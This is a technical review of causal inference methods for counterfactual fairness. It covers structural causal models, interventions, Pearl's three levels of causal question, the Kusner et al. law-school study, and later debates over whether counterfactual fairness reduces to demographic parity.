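# Causal methods for counterfactual fairness and for explaining model behaviour

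## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal inference is the study of how a change in one thing affects another. Its methods come largely from statistics, economics and epidemiology, where researchers study questions such as whether a drug works or a training programme helps people find jobs. Machine learning researchers have since applied these methods to fairness (whether a decision system treats people improperly because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex) and explanation (what in a model's input or internal workings produced a particular output). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) list the two as separate branches of work in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field.

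A single loan decision can raise questions of both fairness and explanation. Suppose a bank refuses an application because a trained model's output was a refusal. The applicant may ask whether the bank would have lent to her had she been of another race. She may also ask why the model's output was a refusal, and which fact in her application was decisive. Both questions compare what happened with something that did not happen, and the bank's records contain only what happened. An engineer can at least investigate the second question by editing the application and running the model again. Nobody can rerun the applicant's life with a different race, which may have affected her schooling, job and address long before she applied. The fairness question therefore requires a model of the world as well as access to the bank's model.

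### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The graphs used here contain no loops, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. A denotes the protected attribute and Y the outcome the bank cares about, with Y = 1 if the borrower repays. If employers discriminate, A affects employment, which in turn affects repayment. Employment is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another.

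A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so trainees would find work more often than non-trainees even if the training had no effect.

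A structural causal model puts equations behind the arrows. In the definition given by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts:

- a set of background variables, U, which nothing in the model causes
- a set of variables inside the model, V
- a function for each variable in V, giving its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables
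- a probability distribution over U

The background variables U represent the factors outside the model that make individuals differ. Once U is fixed, the equations determine every other variable, so an individual can be treated mathematically as a value of U.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sketches a small model of this kind for lending. Employment depends on the protected attribute A and on two background variables, the applicant's qualifications and the employer's prejudice. A qualified applicant gets the job if the employer is unprejudiced or if she does not belong to the group the employer dislikes. A therefore makes no difference to her unless the employer is prejudiced, in which case it determines whether she gets the job, which in turn affects her risk of default. The graph's arrow from A to employment shows that A can affect employment, but the equation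 is needed to work out which applicants it affects.

### Observing and intervening

The expression P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among people whose A happens to equal a, while P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if someone set A to a, overriding whatever normally determines it. In a structural causal model, the intervention do(A=a) replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrows pointing into A. This assumes that setting A does not change the other equations. Wang and colleagues note that the assumption fails when, for instance, giving a treatment also alters how people report the outcome.

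Conditional and interventional probabilities can support opposite conclusions about a treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population of patients, a quarter of whom have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug for it saves resistant patients and kills the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure. In the hospital's records, 74 percent of patients who took the drug survived, against 32 percent of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave it to everyone, 25 percent would survive, and if the official gave it to no one, 40 percent would.

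Records can still give the right answer if they contain the right extra variable. The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σz P(y | a, z) P(z)

To apply the formula, we split the population by z, find the probability of y among people with A = a in each part, and average these probabilities, weighting each by its part's share of the whole population. Here a stands for taking the drug and z for blood pressure. Patients with high blood pressure make up 23.75 percent of the population, and all of those treated survive. Of treated patients without high blood pressure, about 1.64 percent survive. The survival rate if everyone were given the drug is therefore 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. The raw rate of 74 percent among those who took the drug is much higher because high blood pressure is far more common among them than in the whole population.

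Wang and colleagues set out the conditions under which the formula holds. The variables in z must leave no confounding between A and Y. It is enough that z satisfies the backdoor criterion on the graph, meaning that z contains no variable affected by A and blocks every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A. Each value of A must also occur at every value of z, since otherwise there is nobody to compare. Finally, the treatment must be well defined, so that a person's outcome after happening to receive it matches the outcome they would have had if assigned it. Obesity fails this last condition, according to Wang and colleagues, because people can arrive at the same body mass index in many ways. Data alone rarely settle whether such conditions hold, and Kaddour and colleagues describe causal assumptions as in many cases untestable with the data at hand.

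The ban on adjusting for effects of A matters a great deal for fairness, because an analyst who compares applicants of different races with the same income holds a mediator fixed and removes whatever part of the effect of race runs through income. That comparison may be worth making, but it does not measure the total effect of A. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to share no common cause with the outcome. If they are right, P(y | do(a)) equals P(y | a) and no adjustment is needed.

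A causal quantity is identified when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. When there is no suitable set of variables z to adjust for, the quantity can sometimes still be identified using the do-calculus, three rules for turning expressions about interventions into expressions that can be estimated from observed data. Propensity scores, which are probabilities of receiving a treatment given observed characteristics, offer another way to adjust for z.

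### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, sorts questions into three levels. In the table, Y<sub>a</sub> is the value Y would take for an individual if A were set to a.

| Level | Typical expression | A question about lending |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| a) | Does the bank refuse one group more often? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(a)) | How often would the bank refuse if every application carried the same value of A? |
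| Counterfactual | P(Y<sub>a′</sub> = y′ \| a, y) | Would this applicant, whom the bank refused, have got the loan with a different A? |

A counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same individual if one thing had been different, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues borrow a coin-flip example to distinguish it from an intervention. A player who stands to win $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip guesses heads and loses. Intervening to change the guess from tails to heads has no effect on the chance of winning, since either guess wins half the time. But because the player guessed heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, so guessing tails would have won the money.

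The drug example also has a third level. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2 percent would have lived had they taken the drug, while roughly nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived would have died had they taken it. The doctors had been choosing well, which neither the records nor a trial of the drug on everyone would have revealed.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. Further assumptions can make those questions answerable even though more data of the same kind cannot.

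The following lending example is adapted from a construction in medicine. Two banks, North and South, decide on loans using a background variable U, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every group. North lends to anyone with U = 1. South lends to applicants with A = 1 if U = 1, and to applicants with A = 0 if U = 0. Both banks therefore lend to half of each group, and an experiment that assigned A at random would find the same rates. If either bank refuses an applicant with A = 1, her U must be 0. Had she had A = 0 instead, North would still have refused her, but South would have given her the loan. The counterfactual outcome therefore differs between the banks even though their records and experimental results agree.

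The most common statistical tests of fairness belong to the level of association. Ŷ denotes the model's prediction, and Ŷ = 1 leads to a loan.

- **Demographic parity** requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- **Equality of opportunity** requires equal rates of favourable prediction among people who in fact have the good outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

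North and South both satisfy demographic parity. If U is unrelated to repayment, both also satisfy equality of opportunity, even though the protected attribute decides every case at South. Kusner and colleagues raise the same worry about criteria based on average effects of an intervention, because strong discrimination against half the individuals can cancel strong discrimination in favour of the other half.

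Many statisticians express these questions in the notation of potential outcomes. Each person has an outcome Y(1) with treatment and an outcome Y(0) without it, and the data contain only one of the two. Wang and colleagues call this by its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Asking for the average of Y(1) − Y(0) is a question about interventions, while asking for one person's Y(0) given their observed Y(1) is a counterfactual question. A structural causal model yields the potential outcomes directly, by setting the treatment and solving the equations. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains that potential outcomes do not in general yield a structural model, because the structural model includes more assumptions about how the variables relate.

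Some experiments can reach the third level, although Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe the opposite view as a common belief. They point to a 2015 procedure that samples directly from a counterfactual distribution. For example, an experimenter can record which treatment a patient was about to choose and then assign one at random. This gives the outcome under treatment for people who would have gone without it. The difficulty arises with questions that require two versions of the same variable from one individual, a condition that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states formally. The refused applicant's question is of this kind because it involves her employment and her loan decision under both values of A. This obstacle largely disappears for a computer program, because an engineer can restore the same state, change one thing and run it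 again.

### Working out a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues follow Pearl in computing a counterfactual from a structural causal model in three steps. Abduction infers the background variables from the evidence about an individual. Action replaces the equation for the variable of interest with the new value. Prediction solves the altered equations with the inferred background variables.

Take an admissions test on which the score is

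X = 60 + 10A + U

where A is 0 or 1 and U covers everything else about the candidate, averaging zero in each group. A candidate with A = 1 scores 75.

1. **Abduction.** From 75 = 60 + 10 + U, it follows that U = 5.
2. **Action.** Set A to 0.
3. **Prediction.** X = 60 + 0 + 5 = 65.

This candidate would have scored 65. Applying the intervention do(A=0) to the whole population gives an average score of 60, which is correct for the population but not for this candidate, because it ignores the evidence that this candidate does better than most. Changing A in the candidate's file and leaving the score at 75 is also wrong under this model, since A affects the score. If the university admits everyone above 70, it would admit the candidate based on the edited file but would reject the counterfactual candidate.

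With one equation and one unknown, abduction gives a single value of U. In larger models the evidence usually fits many values of U, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them, and prediction gives a distribution of outcomes.

Abduction is the step that rests on an untestable assumption. Data can support the ten-point gap between the groups' averages. They cannot show how U enters the equation. Suppose that U is as likely to be any given amount above zero as below it, and replace the equation with

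X = 60 + 10A + (1 − 2A)U

For candidates with A = 0 this is still 60 + U. For candidates with A = 1 it becomes 70 − U, which has the same distribution as 70 + U. The two equations therefore give the same distribution of scores, both in observed data and in any experiment that sets A, so neither kind of data can distinguish them. Under the new equation, however, a candidate with A = 1 who scored 75 has U = −5 and would have scored 55 with A = 0. If the pass mark is 60, whether this candidate would have passed with A = 0 depends on which equation is used.

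The second equation turns whatever helps one group into a handicap for the other, and most people would reject it as implausible. That judgement is about how the world works and does not come from the scores. Kusner and colleagues accept this, writing that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even with interventional data on every variable. They add that whatever remains of a model after it has passed the available tests should count as conjecture, open to revision when new measurements contradict it.

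## The definition of counterfactual fairness and the first predictors built to meet it

A structural causal model lets an analyst compute what a candidate would have scored with a different protected attribute. In 2017 Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva used that calculation to define a requirement on predictors, which they named counterfactual fairness. They also gave an algorithm for training predictors to meet the requirement and tried the algorithm on data from American law schools.

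### The definition

Let X stand for everything the decision-maker observes about a person apart from A, and let Ŷ<sub>a</sub> be the prediction the person would receive if A were set to a and the change ran through to everything that A affects. In the definition of Kusner and colleagues, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ<sub>a</sub> = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>a′</sub> = y | X = x, A = a)

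for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take.

Both sides condition on the same evidence, the person's actual record. On the left, A keeps its actual value, so this side describes the prediction the person receives. The right side is a counterfactual, computed by abduction, action and prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) state the idea informally in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*: given what we know about this person, we would have made the same prediction had the protected attribute been different.

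The definition compares probabilities because the record may leave the background variables U uncertain. A stricter version would require the two predictions to be equal with certainty. The two versions can differ when a predictor adds fresh random noise in each world, and Kusner and colleagues keep the weaker one because they doubt that such noise is unfair. If a predictor computes its output from the record without randomness, the left side puts all its probability on one number, so the right side must do the same and the two versions coincide.

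In the admissions test example, X = 60 + 10A + U. The candidate with A = 1 who scored 75 has U = 5 and would have scored 65 with A = 0. If the university uses the score itself to predict how well she will do, so that Ŷ = X, her prediction is 75 but would have been 65 with A = 0. This predictor is therefore not counterfactually fair. If the university instead uses Ŷ = U, which is a candidate's score minus her group's average, her prediction is 75 − 70 = 5 and would still have been 65 − 60 = 5 with A = 0. This predictor is counterfactually fair, as is any other function of U.

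The university has to know A to calculate U. It will also treat two candidates with the same score differently, because at 75 points a candidate with A = 1 has U = 5 and one with A = 0 has U = 15. This looks like what the definition was meant to forbid. Kusner and colleagues reply that this compares two different people who share a score, whereas counterfactual fairness compares one person with herself. The reply is persuasive if the ten points reflect an unfair advantage. If they reflect a real difference in preparation that the university has good reason to care about, a critic will want them left in, and the university cannot tell from the equation which is the case.

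### Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute A from the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, can still leave a predictor unfair. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. An insurer wants to predict a driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose a red car, X. The insurer can observe X but not U. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour therefore charges this group more for a preference unrelated to risk, even though it doesn't use race as an input.

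In a linear version of the example,

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

If the insurer regresses Y on X alone, the slope is

λ = βγv<sub>U</sub> / (α²v<sub>A</sub> + β²v<sub>U</sub>)

where v<sub>U</sub> and v<sub>A</sub> are the variances of U and A. Changing a driver's A from 0 to 1 moves X by α and the prediction by λα. With α = β = γ = 1, a variance of 1 for U and half of all drivers in each group, λ is 0.8. The driver's predicted accident rate therefore rises by 0.8 while her true rate stays where it was.

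Regressing Y on both X and A gives a coefficient of γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A. The prediction is then

(γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU

and A has cancelled out. The insurer needs to know race to be fair here, because a red car is evidence of aggression only after allowing for the group's taste in cars.

Adding A back to the regression works only because race has no effect on accidents in this example. In another of their examples, a university predicts graduates' success (Y), which depends on talent (U) and, because of discrimination, on gender (A), so that Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A now reproduces the ηA term, which makes its predictions more accurate but also passes on the discrimination.

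In their policing example, the data also measure the wrong outcome. A city wants to predict crime, but its data record residents' neighbourhoods and arrests, and a resident with no arrest may have committed a crime without being caught. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests. Equality of opportunity compares people who have the same recorded outcome, so it treats the faulty record as correct. Kusner and colleagues would instead model the differences in enforcement and base predictions on the inferred background variables.

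### Predictors that are fair by construction

A variable is a descendant of A if a chain of arrows leads from A to it. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor computed only from non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual.

1. **Abduction.** The record X = x, A = a yields one probability distribution over U, and both sides of the definition use it.
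2. **Action.** The equation for A becomes the constant a on one side and a′ on the other. Every other equation stays as it was.
3. **Prediction.** Let W be a non-descendant of A. The equation for W contains its direct causes and some background variables. A is not among those causes, or among their causes however far back, since otherwise a chain of arrows would run from A to W. For any given value of U, therefore, W comes out the same on both sides.

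A function of such variables also stays the same for any given value of U. Both sides average over the same distribution of U, so they give the same distribution of predictions.

Background variables always qualify because nothing in the model causes them, so the predictor Ŷ = U passed in the admissions example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The insurer's second regression uses A and a descendant of A, yet it is fair because their contributions cancel. Kusner and colleagues say this will not happen in general.

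Under this result, a predictor that must not depend on a child's race could still use the mother's race, which affects the child's race and is not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues accept this odd consequence and attribute it to the choice of protected attributes. They argue that if race is protected, the mother's race should be protected too.

### Why equal average effects are weaker

An analyst wary of individual counterfactuals might settle for a requirement on interventions:

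P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′))

Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that this weaker requirement has an attraction, since it needs no assumption about how two outcomes that nobody can observe together are related. They object to it with an example that works like the bank called South. The averages are equal, yet changing A reverses every person's prediction, so half of them lose by having A = 1 and the other half gain. Counterfactual fairness excludes this predictor. It also implies the weaker requirement, because if each person's prediction has the same distribution under every value of A, the population's does too.

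Restricting the comparison to people with the same X does not help when A affects X. On the admissions test, for example, comparing do(A = 1) with do(A = 0) among candidates who score 75 means comparing people with U = 5 to people with U = 15.

Kusner and colleagues argue that anyone who defends averages by saying that harms and benefits rarely cancel so neatly is already making an assumption about individuals' counterfactuals, and would do better to state it openly.

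### Training a fair predictor

Since U is usually unobserved, a predictor based on it needs a way to infer it. The training algorithm takes a data set and a causal model, which the analyst must supply, and proceeds as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for someone with that person's x and a.
2. Replace the person's row with several copies, one for each drawn value.
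3. Fit a predictor g of the outcome Y, using as inputs only U and any observed non-descendants of A. It can be a logistic regression, a neural network or anything else that minimises a measure of error.
4. For a new applicant, infer the distribution of U from her record and report the average of g over it.

The recorded outcome Y is the target in step 3, but it is not used to infer an individual's U, because an applicant's outcome is not yet known when the decision is made. Y may well reflect past discrimination, but the predictor g can learn only the part of Y that its inputs predict, and according to the causal model, A does not influence those inputs.

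The lemma applies to g(U), but the applicant receives an average of g over the values of U that fit her record. With a different A, the same applicant might have had a different record, which would provide different evidence about U. If the record determines U exactly, as on the admissions test, the average is the same in both worlds. Otherwise the averages can differ even when the causal model is correct.

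Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption under which an analyst can build such a predictor. Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. The analyst needs to know only which variables come after A in the causal order, but when A is race or sex, that may be all of them. Level 1 is easy to confuse with unawareness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, implemented Level 1 by dropping the protected attributes and keeping everything else, arguing that features unaffected by A hardly exist in practice. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that the two approaches are opposites, since unawareness keeps the descendants that Level 1 excludes.

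Level 2 adds unobserved causes, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed variables without fully determining them. Analysts are supposed to choose these causes based on knowledge of the subject. The name an analyst gives a cause can be contentious. In a supplementary study of 38,609 police stops in New York, Kusner and colleagues called their unobserved cause "Criminality" and assumed it was independent of race, but said they did not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

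Level 3 makes the model fully deterministic. A common choice is to write each variable as a function of its causes plus an error term, as in the equation for the admissions test, and to use the error terms as inputs. Level 3 extracts the most information from the data but also assumes the most. Silva points out that an equation such as X = 60 + 10A + U implies that every counterfactual version of a person shares the same error term. He considers a more general model in which the scores a person would get with A = 0 and with A = 1 have some correlation ρ. The shared error term makes ρ equal to 1, while the alternative equation in the previous section, which turned one group's strengths into handicaps, makes it −1. No experiment can distinguish between values of ρ from −1 to 1.

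Whether the predictor is fair depends on this choice. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and ρ is 0.5. A candidate who scored five points above her group's average would, had she belonged to the other group, have scored on average two and a half points above that group's average. The predictor that reports points above the group average is then counterfactually unfair, although it still satisfies demographic parity. This is Silva's main reason for rejecting Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that the two criteria are basically the same.

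### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. It records each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). They predicted the first-year grade, with race and sex as the protected attributes. They believed that race and sex influence all three academic measures, which ruled out a Level 1 predictor.

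For Level 2 they assumed that a single unobserved variable, the student's knowledge K, affects all three measures alongside race (R) and sex (S):

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b<sub>G</sub> + k<sub>G</sub>K + r<sub>G</sub>R + s<sub>G</sub>S, σ<sub>G</sub>)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b<sub>L</sub> + k<sub>L</sub>K + r<sub>L</sub>R + s<sub>L</sub>S))
- FYA ~ Normal(k<sub>F</sub>K + r<sub>F</sub>R + s<sub>F</sub>S, 1)

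The sign ~ means "is drawn from", the Poisson is a distribution for counts, and the lower-case letters are constants to be estimated from the data. The first line gives knowledge (K) the same distribution in every group, so under the model, any gap between groups in the other measures comes from race and sex themselves. The researchers inferred K for each student and trained a predictor, called Fair K, on K alone.

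For Level 3 they used equations with additive errors:

- GPA = b<sub>G</sub> + r<sub>G</sub>R + s<sub>G</sub>S + ε<sub>G</sub>
- LSAT = b<sub>L</sub> + r<sub>L</sub>R + s<sub>L</sub>S + ε<sub>L</sub>
- FYA = b<sub>F</sub> + r<sub>F</sub>R + s<sub>F</sub>S + ε<sub>F</sub>

The errors must be independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another. This version needs no elaborate inference. The researchers predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, subtracted the predictions from the actual values, and used the residuals as estimates of ε<sub>G</sub> and ε<sub>L</sub> to predict the first-year grade. They called this predictor Fair Add.

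They trained every predictor on 80 percent of the students and tested it on the rest. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) later ran a similar comparison in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, as did Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*. Both groups used 20,412 White, Black and Asian students, treated race as the only protected attribute, and added a predictor that predicts the same grade for everyone. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the test data, a measure of typical error that weights large errors heavily. Lower values are better.

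| Predictor | Inputs | Kusner and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | – | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Full | all features | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Unaware | protected attributes removed | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.904 |
| Fair Add | additive errors | 0.918 | – | – |

The original numbers are reproducible. *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, a replication published as a code repository, came within 0.01 of all four.

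Kusner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and Fair K's error is only about 6 percent above that of the full predictor. The loss looks larger when the predictors are compared with the constant guess. In the run by Ma and colleagues, the full predictor accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in first-year grades, the unaware predictor for about 9 percent and Fair K for about 4 percent. Test scores and earlier grades predict first-year grades only weakly, and Fair K loses more than half of that predictive power. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because in the run by Tian and colleagues Fair K accounts for about 8 percent and beats the unaware predictor, which reverses the order found in the other two studies.

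Fair K is still a standard baseline. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, ran it on the Black and White students in the survey and found that its error was 8.6 percent higher than an unconstrained model's. They attribute the higher error to its use of K alone, which discards the other information in the scores.

### What the fairness check left untested

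The errors in the table show how well each predictor forecasts grades. To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues needed the grades students would have had with another race or sex, which no survey contains. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and used it to generate one set of students with their observed race and sex and another with these changed. They then trained the full and unaware predictors on both sets and compared the distributions of predicted grades, which should match if a predictor is fair.

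When race was changed, the curves differed under both predictors, though less under the unaware one. When sex was changed, they nearly matched. The researchers attribute the near match to sex having little influence on the scores in the fitted model. The GPA weights were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the LSAT weight was 1.1 for both.

Matching curves are weaker evidence of fairness than mismatched curves are of unfairness, because the comparison is between whole populations. A predictor that harmed some students and helped others equally could still produce matching curves, just as South passes a test of average effects. If the assumed model is correct, the mismatch for race shows that the two ordinary predictors are unfair.

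The check could not show whether the model is correct, because the students used to test the other predictors were simulated under the same assumptions that make Fair K fair. Kusner and colleagues foresaw this criticism and called it unwarranted. They argue that researchers normally evaluate causal methods on simulated data that fit the assumptions, because the purpose is to see how a method behaves with a limited sample when its assumptions hold. They left robustness to later work. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it gives a law school no reason to believe that the predictor would treat its applicants fairly.

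NIPS accepted the paper in 2017 and made the referees' reports public. One referee asked for experiments with measurement error, with causal effects that vary between people, and with mistaken assumptions. The referee also warned about selection bias, which arises when the way people enter a data set distorts the relationships within it. The law-school survey could have this bias because everyone in it had already been admitted. Suppose that schools require the same LSAT score from everyone and that one group faces obstacles that lower its scores. Members of that group who get in will tend to have more knowledge than their classmates, but the Level 2 model assumes that knowledge is distributed equally across groups. A model fitted to these students would understate the obstacles.

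*FairPFN* (2025) draws the graph differently, adding arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades, which it describes as more realistic. Fair Add would still be counterfactually fair under this change if the relationships are linear, because the part of the LSAT score that race and sex do not predict would still be a mixture of error terms. It would generally not be counterfactually fair if the effect of race varied from student to student, since the unpredicted part of a student's score would then also depend on race.

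Ma and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong causal model using artificial data, for which they knew the true model. They trained a predictor of the Fair K type once with the true model and once with a mistaken one, and measured how far its predictions shifted when the protected attribute changed. With the mistaken model, the shift rose from 3.07 to 3.79, while the prediction error fell from 1.34 to 1.30. An analyst working with real data, where the true model is unknown, would have seen only the drop in error.

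## Objections to counterfactual fairness and the replies

Counterfactual fairness faces objections even when the analyst has the right causal model. Some critics argue that it adds almost nothing to demographic parity. Others show that following it can lead an institution to results that nobody wants. Philosophers and social scientists ask whether a person's race or sex could be different while the person stayed the same.

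### The claim that it reduces to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter first argue that the background variables U must be independent of A, because nothing in the model causes U and, in the causal graphs they know of, nothing causes A either. They then prove two theorems.

The first objection is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. By definition, the prediction for each person with A = a has the same distribution as it would have had with A = a′. Averaging over group a shows that the group's predictions have the same distribution as they would have had with A = a′. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of predictions that group a′ receives.

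The second theorem shows, conversely, that a predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. If U is the original predictor's output, the new predictor returns U unchanged, so everyone gets the same prediction as before. Demographic parity makes U independent of A, and changing A does not affect a prediction that depends only on U.

If both theorems held in general, an institution could skip the causal model and simply equalise the groups. Rosenblatt and Witter give an algorithm for doing so. It takes an ordinary prediction ȳ for a member of group a and returns

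ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μ<sub>a</sub>) / σ<sub>a</sub>

where μ<sub>a</sub> and σ<sub>a</sub> are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are those of the whole population. Suppose two groups of equal size average 60 and 70 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The overall mean is 65 and the overall standard deviation about 11.2. A candidate who scores 75 in the higher group is half a standard deviation above her group's mean, so she receives 65 + 0.5 × 11.2, or 70.6. A candidate who scores 65 in the lower group receives the same. A second version of the algorithm matches percentiles and does not need the scores to be normally distributed.

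They compared both versions with the predictors of Kusner and colleagues on the law-school data, using four groups defined by race and sex. They tested parity with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the predictions and compares the groups' average ranks. A p-value near zero means that a gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance if the groups had the same distribution.

| Predictor | Error | p-value for parity |
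|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Protected attributes removed | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 (additive errors) | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Standardising algorithm | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Percentile version | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The two simple algorithms have lower errors than the Level 2 predictor, and all three pass the parity test. The Level 3 predictor is more accurate than all three but fails the test. Rosenblatt and Witter found that both of its inputs, the residuals of grades and of test scores, still differed between groups. The additive model therefore does not fit these data, and a parity test is an easy way to detect this.

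Rosenblatt and Witter also ranked 40 Black men by each predictor. The simple algorithms kept the order given by the model with all features, while the causal predictors changed it. Rosenblatt and Witter regard a stable order as a reason for trust. Silva replies that predictors using different information will naturally disagree when grades are this hard to predict. In his own run, the order given by an ordinary regression agreed only weakly with the order of the students' actual grades, so it is not obvious why a fair predictor should preserve the regression's order.

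### Silva's counterexample

Silva accepts the first theorem only in the special case where the predictor uses background variables alone and the protected attribute A shares no common cause with any other variable. The theorem fails for other fair predictors. For example, if only the child's race is protected, a fair predictor can use the mother's race, and its predictions will then differ between racial groups.

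Silva rejects the second theorem because its proof obtains U by renaming the predictor's output, whereas in a causal model U has to be something about the person that would stay the same if A changed. Rosenblatt and Witter say they are free to choose their causal model, so they have shown only that the predictor is fair under some causal model. Silva points out that a critic can just as easily choose a model that fits the same data and makes the predictor unfair.

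His counterexample uses the model of correlated scores from the previous section, where X<sub>0</sub> and X<sub>1</sub> are the scores a person would get with A = 0 and A = 1. Each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is again 0.5. The predictor outputs the score. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds and the standardising algorithm would change nothing.

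Now take an applicant with A = 0 and a score of x = 1. Given that X<sub>0</sub> = 1, the score she would have had with A = 1 is normally distributed with

mean ρx = 0.5 and variance 1 − ρ² = 0.75.

Her actual prediction is certain to be 1, while her counterfactual prediction is spread around 0.5. The two distributions differ, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. If the university admits everyone who scores above zero, she gets in, but with A = 1 she would have had a 28 percent chance of rejection.

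No data can identify ρ, the correlation between X<sub>0</sub> and X<sub>1</sub> in the same person, because we observe only X<sub>0</sub> for an applicant with A = 0 and only X<sub>1</sub> for an applicant with A = 1. The data determine only the separate distribution of each score. This would be true even in an experiment that assigned A at random, since we would still observe one score per person.

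Silva is right that parity guarantees counterfactual fairness only with an extra assumption, such as the shared error term that makes ρ equal to 1. Rosenblatt and Witter still have a practical point, since an analyst who would make that assumption anyway may get much the same predictions by standardising.

### Settings in which a group measure is enough

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a middle position. They prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure in certain causal settings. Depending on how the data became biased, that measure is demographic parity, equalised odds or calibration. Equalised odds requires equal rates of favourable prediction across groups among people with the same actual outcome, whether good or bad. Calibration requires equal rates of good outcomes across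 groups among people with the same prediction.

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent measure | Gap in their experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the authorities record a crime, but not whether a person commits it | Demographic parity | 0.0005 |
| Selection on the outcome | Lab results exist only for people who had a test, and both illness and social class affect who has one | Equalised odds | 0.0021 |
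| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on its customers, and finances and race both affect who becomes one | Calibration | 0.0040 |

The last column comes from census data on income, to which Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. They built a fair predictor by running an ordinary model twice for each person, once with each value of A, and averaging the two predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. The fairness measure matching each bias was close to zero, while others were not. For instance, the calibration gap was 0.82 in the data with measurement error.

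The same experiment casts doubt on the usual way of measuring how much accuracy a fair predictor loses. On the data with measurement error, the fair predictor was right 77.0 percent of the time and the ordinary one 82.8 percent. On data without the error, the fair predictor was right 82.0 percent of the time and the ordinary one 80.3 percent. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be accuracy at reproducing faulty records.

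The equivalences need three assumptions. First, A shares no common cause with the other variables. Second, the association between A and the outcome is purely spurious, so once A is known, only the parts of the record that A does not affect help predict the outcome. Third, faithfulness holds, which means that no two causal effects cancel exactly.

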